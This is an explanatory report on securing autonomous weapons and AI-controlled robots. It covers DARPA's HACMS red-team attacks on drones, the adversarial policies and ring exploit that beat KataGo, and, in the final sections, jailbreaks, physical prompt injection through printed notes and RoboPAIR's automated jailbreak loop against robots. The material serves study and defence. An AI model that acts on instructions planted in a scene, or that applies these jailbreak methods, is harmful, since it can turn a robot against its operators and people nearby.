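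A protected chip can erase the keys when somebody opens the robot's case. A skilled laboratory may eventually defeat such a chip, but the delay gives the unit time to cancel the credentials. The mine blast might also trigger the erasure and lock out the owner. A capable AI could recognise enemy soldiers around the robot and erase the keys before the soldiers touch it, provided it didn't mistake the unit's own mechanics for the enemy. The soldiers can still take the machine gun off its mount and fire it by hand.

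Suppose instead that there is no mine and that at 5:55 the robot is covering soldiers as they retreat. Its operator is nearby and has a working short-range radio link, but the enemy is jamming the link to headquarters that carries the key renewals. At 6:00 the key expires and the gun stops accepting orders in the middle of the fight. Soldiers may die because of a safeguard against theft, even though there is no thief.

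The designer could give the operator an emergency code that extends the permission by an hour, but an enemy who captured the operator might get the code. This override makes more sense for a robot that fights beside its crew than for one several kilometres ahead, which the enemy is more likely to reach first.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American rule on autonomous weapons. It sets security goals but does not require any of the access-control designs above.

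| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders | Cybersecurity "appropriate" to the possible consequences | Keys, roles and the number of approvers |
| Captured weapons | Anti-tamper mechanisms | Whether keys erase themselves, and how to cancel them |
| Time and place | The weapon must stay within the limits its commander intended, or else stop or get further operator input | Whether permissions expire, and what happens when the link is down |
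| AI | Resilience against adversarial attacks and spoofing | Which permissions the AI has |
| Testing | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, with repeated cyber tests | The length of the tests and the skill of the red team |

The directive refers designers to more general Pentagon instructions for details of cybersecurity. Several project officials told GAO in 2018 that the Pentagon had developed its standard security controls for ordinary information technology rather than weapons. The directive also requires that operators have adequate training and controls they can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). This could help prevent the kind of failure GAO described, in which an attack went unnoticed.

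The 2023 wording broadened the directive's idea of interference but may have weakened one clause. In 2012 the US Department of Defense required weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could let outsiders take control. The current clause refers only to "failures". The definition of failure includes cyberattacks and spoofing, but it describes minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level. The clause might therefore not apply if an intruder drove a robot over to the enemy without firing a shot, although the separate cybersecurity requirement still would.

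The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a cargo robot until someone arms it. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it may not cover some fibre-optic attack drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the police or the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, which is close to a requirement for access control. The memorandum also tells agencies to write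 contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling important AI systems without federal approval. A supplier who can switch off a weapon has a powerful form of access, even if it isn't listed among the operators' permissions. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, AI systems must also be tested for security and reliability.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not an operator in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A designer therefore can't assume that a person will approve each shot and catch a forged order. NOTUS also reported that a Senate defence bill would require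 the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

CSIS argues that the revised directive should cover both drones and the software that assigns targets to many of them. Its argument is mainly about who decides to strike, but there is also a security reason. An intruder who controlled that software could send orders to a whole group of drones, and each drone would accept them as genuine.

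### The UN principle on hacking

In 2019 the countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which CNAS (2021) used as a reference for its own proposals. One principle is that countries developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists will obtain the weapons.

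The principles are not legally binding, and this one only requires a country to consider the problem. A government that considered encrypting its drones' video but decided against it because of the cost, as the United States did with the Predator, could still claim to have followed the principle.

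## The DARPA aircraft with mathematically verified software

From 2012 to 2017, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, tried to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, several teams rebuilt the software of drones and ground vehicles, and a red team attacked the rebuilt vehicles. According to DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, the goal was technology for building machines that work correctly and meet suitable safety and security requirements.

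### The unprotected aircraft

The programme's aircraft researchers worked on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The quadcopter had open-source software, and everyone in the programme could study it.

Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, led the red team, working with the security company Assured Information Security and Oxford University. The team spent six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and their source code, and found serious flaws in all of them. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards recount in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the testers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then controlled the drone. None of the wartime reports from Ukraine describes such a complete takeover. The manufacturer had probably cared more about ensuring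 that somebody could always control the drone than about keeping strangers out.

The Little Bird was no safer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2013 the red team gained enough access to its software to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere.

DARPA then set the rules for the rebuilt vehicles. The attackers would know the whole design, including all the source code, but could not touch the vehicle, and everyone would assume that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. The rule against physical access leaves out an important threat to armed ground robots, which enemy soldiers may drag away.

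### What a proof about software establishes

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program does what its specification requires. As a simple example, this three-line program limits how high a drone may fly, in metres:

```
if requested > 120:
    return 120
return requested
```

The specification might be that the result never exceeds 120, whatever height somebody requests. The proof has two cases. If the request is above 120, the program returns 120, which is allowed. Otherwise, the program returns the request unchanged, which is also allowed because it is 120 or less. These two cases cover every possible request, whereas a tester could try a million heights and still miss one that fails.

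However, a program that always returned 0 would also meet this specification, and the drone would never take off. The specification must therefore also require the program to return any request of 120 or less unchanged. Even then, the specification doesn't cover the altimeter. If the altimeter reads 100 metres too low, the drone can climb to 220 metres even though the program does what the proof guarantees.

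For a large program, the specification is usually a simpler program. The researchers prove that the real program never does anything that the simple one could not. So if the simple program can never break a certain safety rule, the real one can't either. Klein and colleagues give the example of code that decides which program runs next. The simple version takes about five lines and picks any program that is ready, or none. The real version has hundreds of lines because it has to be fast.

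### How isolation protects the flight controls

Proving everything about an aircraft's software was impractical, so the HACMS researchers concentrated on a small core that isolates the other parts from one another. They used seL4, a microkernel, the part of an operating system that needs full control of the hardware. It has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux.

Programs on seL4 can use memory or send messages only if they hold a "capability", a token that names one object and the permitted uses of it. seL4's developers proved that no program can gain more rights than the designer's policy allows, or change data that the policy puts off limits. They also proved that a program can't learn another's secrets without permission, except perhaps by timing how long operations take.

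The quadcopter ended up with two computers. The flight computer kept it stable, and the mission computer communicated with the ground. On the mission computer, seL4 ran an ordinary copy of Linux, with the camera software and Wi-Fi, in a separate compartment called a partition. A small cryptography program outside Linux checked each command from the ground before passing it to the flight computer. An attack through the camera would go as follows:

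1. The attacker finds a flaw in the camera software and gains root access to Linux. The attacker can now delete or replace anything in that partition.
2. The attacker tries to read the secret key from the cryptography program's memory. Linux holds no capability for that memory, so seL4 blocks the attempt.
3. The attacker tries to send an order straight to the flight computer. Linux has no capability for that connection either.
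4. The attacker sends a forged order to the cryptography program, over the channel that normally carries camera data to the ground. The order lacks a valid code, so the program does not forward it.

Root access on the Unitree robots gave an intruder control of the motors, but here it gives control of only a camera. The kernel applies the same limits to the original camera software and to the attacker's replacement, so it doesn't have to detect whether a program is malicious. Cohen's proof that no detector can catch every virus is therefore not an obstacle.

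### The red team's attacks

The first rebuilt quadcopter did not yet use seL4. The researchers had rewritten much of its software in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors, and the drone had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it would reject any message that was malformed or lacked authentication. The Vision 60 robot dog in the first INCIBE advisory had no such check more than a decade later. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but failed to break in over the radio. A security expert at DARPA, which had paid for the drone, called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

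In the second round, 18 months later, the researchers added seL4 and gave the attackers root access to the Linux partition, as if they had already found a flaw there. The attackers could run any code they wanted in the partition, but after six weeks they had not escaped it or disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera software, but the drone kept flying normally.

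Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the work on the Little Bird. They first moved the existing software into a partition on seL4, then split it into several partitions, and then rewrote the most critical parts. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

In February 2017 the Little Bird took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew itself around the nearby hills with the safety pilot on board. During the flight, malicious camera software attacked the mission computer, as did a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. Portable drives had similarly carried the malware at Creech. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

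These tests were harder than most that GAO studied. Six weeks is short for an intelligence service, but the testers had root access and full source code, which is much of what a longer attack might have achieved.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards managed the programme for DARPA, and Klein's team had built seL4, so both groups had reasons to present the work favourably. The red team's account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more mixed. It praises "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that flaws remained at the end. An air vehicle crossed a geofence, the software boundary meant to keep it inside a permitted area, because the specification did not match what its designers had intended. Testers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software had a poor model of how quickly it could brake. Other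 flaws were in communications security, much of which was outside the programme's scope, or arose because engineers overestimated what a tool guaranteed.

The geofence result appears to conflict with one of the programme's claims. Fisher and colleagues write that in the last demonstration neither malware from a maintenance worker nor a malicious camera could make the Little Bird leave its permitted zone. Draper doesn't say which air vehicle crossed its boundary, or how, so both statements may be true. But someone who read only Fisher and colleagues' account would get too favourable an impression.

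### What the proofs leave out

A proof holds only if its assumptions do, and several of the attacks described earlier get around the assumptions without breaking the proof.

| Problem | Why verified software doesn't prevent it |
|---|---|
| Jamming | The software can act correctly on a message only if the message arrives |
| Spoofed position | The software calculates correctly from false data, so a geofence might keep the drone inside the wrong area |
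| Stolen keys | An order with the right code passes the check, whoever sent it |
| Hardware faults | The proofs assume that the processor and memory behave as described |
| Wrong specification | The program does what the designers wrote down instead of what they wanted |
| Unverified parts | They can still fail, and can pass false data to the parts that work |

The last row is particularly important for weapons. According to Klein and colleagues, the worst that an intruder in the Little Bird's camera partition could do was to send incorrect data to the program that managed the mission, and that program checked the data. The Little Bird was unarmed, but on an armed robot the same partition might contain the software that finds targets. An intruder there could not fire the weapon, but could show the operator an enemy soldier who doesn't exist. A simple check can reject an impossible coordinate,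 but it can't determine whether a reported soldier is real.

The researchers also never proved that the whole aircraft was secure. They proved theorems about the kernel and some of the connections between programs, and relied on informal arguments for the rest. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides on seL4, lists further gaps in the kernel's proofs. Nobody had yet verified the code that starts the kernel, and the proofs treated the processor's caches only in simplified form.

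Such gaps can contain bugs. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. He found a few even in CompCert, a compiler that its author had proved correct, but they were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware. Regehr's team tested the verified part for six years of processor time and found none of the errors it had found in every other compiler it tested.

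### The cost, and the lack of verified drones in service

Fisher and colleagues estimate that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct, plus nine to improve the proof tools. Its proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. Klein and colleagues count 18 person-years for all the proofs about seL4, which they put at 8,700 lines of code. Adding the two person-years of design and writing gives 20, compared with six for a similar kernel without proofs, so the verified kernel took about 3.3 times as much work. It is also slightly slower, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel.

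The proofs for seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 18 person-years. At that rate, proofs of the same depth for the quadcopter's 80,000 lines would have taken about 165 person-years, so the researchers proved much less about most of that code. But seL4 is free to use, and the next aircraft can reuse its existing proofs. Klein and colleagues estimate that a new system of this kind would need a few person-weeks of extra proof work. That excludes splitting up its existing software, which may well take more effort.

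DARPA also tried to interest the rest of the military. During the last phase, researchers studied how to use the methods on small ground robots, self-driving transport vehicles, networked weapons and satellites. Some of these studies produced a demonstration on part of a system, and others only a report. Fisher says in *Formal Methods at Scale* that Congress then directed the Pentagon to study the HACMS methods. This directive did not require the Pentagon to use them.

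Nobody appears to have publicly identified an armed drone in service in 2026 that runs seL4 or similarly verified software. One may exist in secret, since armies rarely disclose what software their weapons run. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require mathematically verified software, and the makers of the robot dogs had left out even ordinary authentication. Lack of demand is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than lack of technology.

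In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed the proof that the seL4 kernel protects secrets on 64-bit Arm processors, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has started on a proof of the start-up process for those processors. The developers have to redo much of this work for each processor family, and a robot with an unsupported processor doesn't get the full guarantee.

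### What a smarter AI would have added

The aircraft resisted takeover because of how engineers had divided up the software. No AI on board judged whether an order looked suspicious. The closest thing to AI on the quadcopter was the camera's vision software, which the designers had put in the untrusted partition and the attackers destroyed. A far more capable vision program would have been just as vulnerable, because an attacker with root access can delete any program in that partition.

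The same arrangement could limit the damage if an attacker took over a modern AI. A designer could let the AI propose routes and targets but give it no capability for the trigger, and have a small verified program release the weapon only after an authenticated order. A compromised AI then couldn't fire on its own, but it could still propose a false target that the operator approves. If the army wants the AI to fire without human approval, the designer has to give it that capability, and an intruder in its partition gets it too.

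### AI that writes the proofs

AI may be more useful for this kind of protection during software development, long before a mission. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models unusually well because their mistakes do little harm. A small program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. The checker could contain a bug, but it is much smaller than the software it protects.

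In early 2026, AI results on seL4 proofs were still modest. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the project. The previous best was 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems. The task was easier than verifying a new kernel because people had already worked out which theorems to prove, the model received the relevant definitions and earlier results, and it had trained on other seL4 proofs. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed two general models failing to prove another seL4 theorem after about a minute of reasoning.

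The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help verify a different kind of software, a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts. According to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind the proof checker Lean, the 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. If the estimate is right, the work would have been four to five times faster. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, while Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies. The repairs could matter a great deal for military robots, because their makers change the software often and each change can break a proof.

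By the autumn AI was writing proofs on a much larger scale than human specialists could. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They show that the compiled code doesn't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated tests had missed.

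HACMS had advised against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. Anthropic's project, however, used libraries that already existed. Leip (2026), *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, also describes a proof about existing software, in this case a complete Linux program at the level of machine instructions. AI models made the proof with guidance from human experts. If this works for robots, a manufacturer might be able to verify much of the software it already sells without rewriting it.

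A proof that a program never crashes is weaker than the proof of seL4, which covers everything the kernel does. The weaker proof would have ruled out the memory error that gave Laflamme root access to the Unitree G1, but not UniPwn, in which the robot ran a command hidden in the name of a Wi-Fi network without crashing. It also would not have protected the Vision 60, whose software could have been free of memory errors and still acted on valid messages from anyone.

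Google DeepMind went further in November, using AI agents to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. The agents wrote over three million lines of proof (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, 2026). Klein and colleagues had assumed that the quadcopter's cryptography was correct. AI could now help prove that too, although nobody seems to have reported doing so for a drone's datalink.

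Together these results suggest that AI is making proofs much easier to produce but has had less effect on the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the HACMS red team had found the same weakness in 2017.

Some specifications are short. When an AI verified a version of zlib, a program that compresses files, the main theorem was only that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, according to slides by the computer scientist de Moura. A weapon is harder to specify. The rule "fire only on an authenticated order" would still let a robot act on a recording of yesterday's order, an order from a stolen tablet or an order to fire at its own unit. A counter in each message blocks the recording, and keys that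 expire limit the use of the tablet. To rule out the third, somebody would have to define the robot's own unit in terms that its sensors can measure, and a proof checker can't verify that the definition is right.

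## How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Verified software can keep an intruder away from a robot's controls, but an opponent can still put the AI in a situation it handles badly. Researchers can study this danger on its own in the board game Go, where an opponent can't steal a password or jam a signal, only place stones. The best Go programs play far better than any human, so they should be very hard to trick if more capable AI is reliably more robust.

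In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to enclose more territory, and a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. KataGo, published in 2019, is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches possible continuations. Researchers measure the length of this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Even without search, it plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe.

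### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to defeat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but the attacking program had no access to the numbers inside it. The training worked as follows:

1. The attacker starts with random moves and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, which doesn't learn from its defeats.
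2. The attacker learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't come to imitate KataGo.
3. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It begins against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it starts to win, it moves on to stronger versions and longer searches.

Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass when that ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. The researchers then added a simple rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost every game. But when they trained a new attacker against the repaired program, it found a different weakness. That training took 14% of KataGo's computing, or about three weeks on 100 graphics processors.

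The table gives the second attacker's results against KataGo without the added rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. The last two rates come from so few games that the difference between them could be chance, but longer searches clearly helped overall. The researchers also examined ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. However, in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. Even 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, and a robot under fire has far less time to decide.

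The attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It had been trained to exploit the mistakes of one opponent, and people don't make those mistakes. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the attacker planned its moves as if people would reply like KataGo. The researchers doubted that a better model of human play would have changed the result.

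### The ring, and Pelrine's 14 wins

KataGo's weakness concerns groups of stones that form a closed ring. An attacker exploits it in three steps:

1. Place a small group of stones and lure KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Close off the last means of escape before KataGo defends, then capture the whole ring.

The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A human player can see the danger much earlier.

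Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and another of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, shows that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. The trap also worked in the remaining game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. The computer helped Pelrine only before the games, though Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* could suggest that it also helped during play. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

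Other programs had the same weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, a separate Go program, at 100,000 visits, and other people used the ring against several more, including the Chinese company Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public. People who understood the idea could apply it to unfamiliar opponents far better than the program that had discovered it. Without further training, that program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo.

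### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained a ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against a similarly trained version that used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. They also put a copy through nine rounds of training, with an attacker learning to beat it and the copy learning to resist.

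For their last defence, the researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo used. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer suspected that such a network evaluates whether stones are safe by a local method that fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

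They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The 27% result in the table comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
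| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 4% is the best result for the defence. Training against a series of attackers, combined with a longer search, nearly stopped an attacker from outside the series. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of its games against the defended program with a search 16 times as long, and training that attacker took about a quarter of the computing that went into the defended program. All the attacks in the table used some form of ring. The rings look only slightly different to a human, but the defended programs often failed to apply what they had learned about one ring to the next.

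The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The December 2023 version of KataGo would give away two stones for no benefit and then be unable to recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. At 512 visits it lost 91% of its games this way, although its network receives information about which moves that rule forbids. Longer searches worked better against this attack than against the rings.

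The vision transformer was weaker than KataGo, so the new design was not tested at KataGo's level. It won two of three games against professionals, and according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, one of those wins came in a rematch after the opponent agreed to avoid a certain pattern. Still, the test shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it instead, because a program that plays only itself may rarely encounter a dangerous ring.

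### New networks and a match in Seoul

KataGo now uses transformers too. Its first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and its strongest rated network is now a transformer, according to KataGo's training website. Those ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure ordinary playing strength. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against specially trained attackers. They may resist such attackers better than the 2024 transformer, which had far less training, but their ratings don't show this.

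Both research teams had suggested training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of only itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial of this idea in a two-player fighting game. Programs trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. But a new attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them, and people could beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing their low kicks well.

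In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul after losing the first game. He had a two-stone head start in the second game, which he won, according to Seoul Shinmun's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026). Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributed his win in the deciding game to avoiding fights and concentrating on territory. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had already done so. The versions of the program differed, but Shin needed two extra stones to win by what seems to have been ordinary good play, while an amateur who knew the program's weakness could give it nine stones and still win.

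### Why a good average doesn't rule out a terrible worst case

A Go rating is an average over the opponents a program happens to meet. Suppose they use strategy *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and the program loses to that strategy with probability *L*(*a*). Its average loss rate is

ε = Σ *p*(*a*)·*L*(*a*)

No term can exceed the sum, so *L*(*a*) ≤ ε / *p*(*a*). If the program loses one game in 1,000 overall, it can lose at most 1% of its games to a strategy that a tenth of its opponents use. For a strategy that one opponent in 100,000 uses, the formula gives an upper limit of 10,000%, so the program could lose every such game without any visible effect on its rating.

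An attacker who knows the rare strategy can use it every time, and ordinary use may not reveal it beforehand. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo in the about three years it had been public, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the ring. Similarly, a robot's target-recognition software could score 99.9% on a million images from real patrols and still fail whenever somebody hangs a particular pattern on a vehicle.

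Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. But some features of Go should favour the defender. The program is far better than its human opponents, the attacker can make only legal moves, and learning to resist attacks need not make a program worse at the ordinary game. Tseng and colleagues note that image classifiers and language models also fail on inputs designed to mislead them. On a battlefield the attacker has many more options than in Go, including paint, smoke, decoys and false signals.

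### Practising on a copy

Pelrine beat KataGo without taking over the computer it ran on. The military equivalent would be to lure a robot into an ambush or make its software overlook a tank.

The comparison with robots is also weaker because the researchers could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and could lose as often as necessary without alerting anyone. An enemy who tries out tricks on a robot in the field may lose people or equipment with each failure, and the robot's operator may notice. A human supervisor could be especially useful against a trick like the ring, which fools the program but is obvious to a person, if the supervisor is watching and can still intervene.

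An army can also update its robots. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against an attack that stays the same takes little computing. In their nine rounds of training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But after KataGo's developers trained it to resist the ring, making the attack work again took about 1,150 days of further training on one graphics processor, or less than 12 days on 100. An army might struggle to update robots that often when many are offline. Attackers from later rounds could also beat earlier versions of the program, so a robot that had missed an update might be vulnerable to new attacks as well as old ones.

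Keeping the AI secret would also help. The attacking program's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that practice on a similar system is a poor substitute for practice on the real one. Secrecy helps less if the army built its AI from a public model, or if the trick is simple enough for a person to adapt, as the ring was.

A captured robot or a leaked model gives attackers a copy to practise on. They don't need to read the model's code, since the program that beat KataGo had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network. Captors who can switch a robot on could show pictures to its camera and record how it reacts. At 30 images a second, one robot could process about 2.6 million a day. If they can extract the model, they can run it on as many computers as they can afford.

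The army's best response would be to make a captured robot refuse to run and to retrain the AI in the others. Retraining would make the captured copy less useful to the enemy, since different versions of KataGo had partly different weaknesses. By the end of its training, the program that tricked KataGo into passing won almost every game against the latest version without search, but only about 22% of games against an older one.

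## Attacks on robots and agents run by language models

KataGo's opponents could attack it only through legal moves, whereas a robot run by a language model accepts sentences, which almost anyone can write. A language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT on these models, and engineers also use the models to plan what robots do and to run software agents, which read email, write code or use a web browser on someone's behalf. Researchers have attacked software agents far more often than robots, so most of the evidence on whether capability protects a language model comes from agents.

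### From a sentence to a movement

A language model puts out text, while a motor needs an electrical signal. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, describe the chain that connects them, which works roughly like this:

1. The model receives the operator's instruction, such as "check the shed", and a description of what the robot's sensors detect. Engineers have also given it a list of the actions the robot can perform.
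2. It writes a plan made up of those actions: walk to the shed, point the camera at the door, take a picture.
3. Ordinary software translates each step into commands for the motors.
4. The robot moves, its sensors report the result, and the model corrects the plan if something went wrong.

Safety filters for chatbots mostly check the words for harmful content. That works less well for a robot, because the same order to move forward is harmless in an open field and disastrous at the edge of a cliff.

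Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that such a model inherits the weaknesses of the language model inside it. It also learns from recordings of robot movements, some from possibly unvetted sources, so an attacker could plant a hidden flaw during training. And it may not produce a written plan that another program could check.

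### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model complies anyway, for instance by presenting it as a scene in a film. To use one, an attacker needs a way to give the model instructions. If an armed robot accepts only authenticated commands, the attacker has to capture an operator's unlocked tablet, but if the robot also takes spoken orders, the attacker might only need to be close enough for it to hear them.

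In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides orders in something the model will read while working for its rightful user, such as an email, a web page or a sign on a wall. The model receives this text together with the user's instruction and may act on both. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from an attack on the sensors. The camera reads the sign correctly, but the model then mistakenly treats it as an order. Encrypting the datalink doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need access to the command channel.

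Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested prompt injection using printed notes. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. One of 20 notes lay on the table. Some notes gave a different sorting rule, some contradicted the operator, and others were worded as a system update or a safety notice. GPT-4o produced the plan the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The models saw only photographs and returned written plans, which no robot arm carried out.

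*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that works without access to the model and without knowing what the user has asked. An enemy who puts up a sign and waits for a robot to pass is in roughly the same position.

Samarakoon's team also tested three simple defences: telling the model to ignore writing in the scene, having it check its plan in a separate step, and masking any text in the picture. All three reduced the attacks substantially, but they might make a robot worse at jobs that involve reading labels. A military robot that ignores all writing will drive past a genuine minefield warning, but if it obeys every sign, the enemy can close a road with a cardboard one. Cardboard signs can fool soldiers too, but soldiers are more likely to question who put them there.

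### RoboPAIR, 2024

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboPAIR, a program that automates the search for jailbreaks. An attacking language model writes a request, and the robot's model answers it. Two other models score the answer, one for how harmful it is and the other for whether the robot could carry it out, since a plan that uses a function the robot lacks does nothing. The attacking model receives the scores and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

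| Target | Language model | What the attacker knew | What the test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot | GPT-4o | Part of the design | A real robot |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog | GPT-3.5 | Nothing, and could only speak to it | A real robot |
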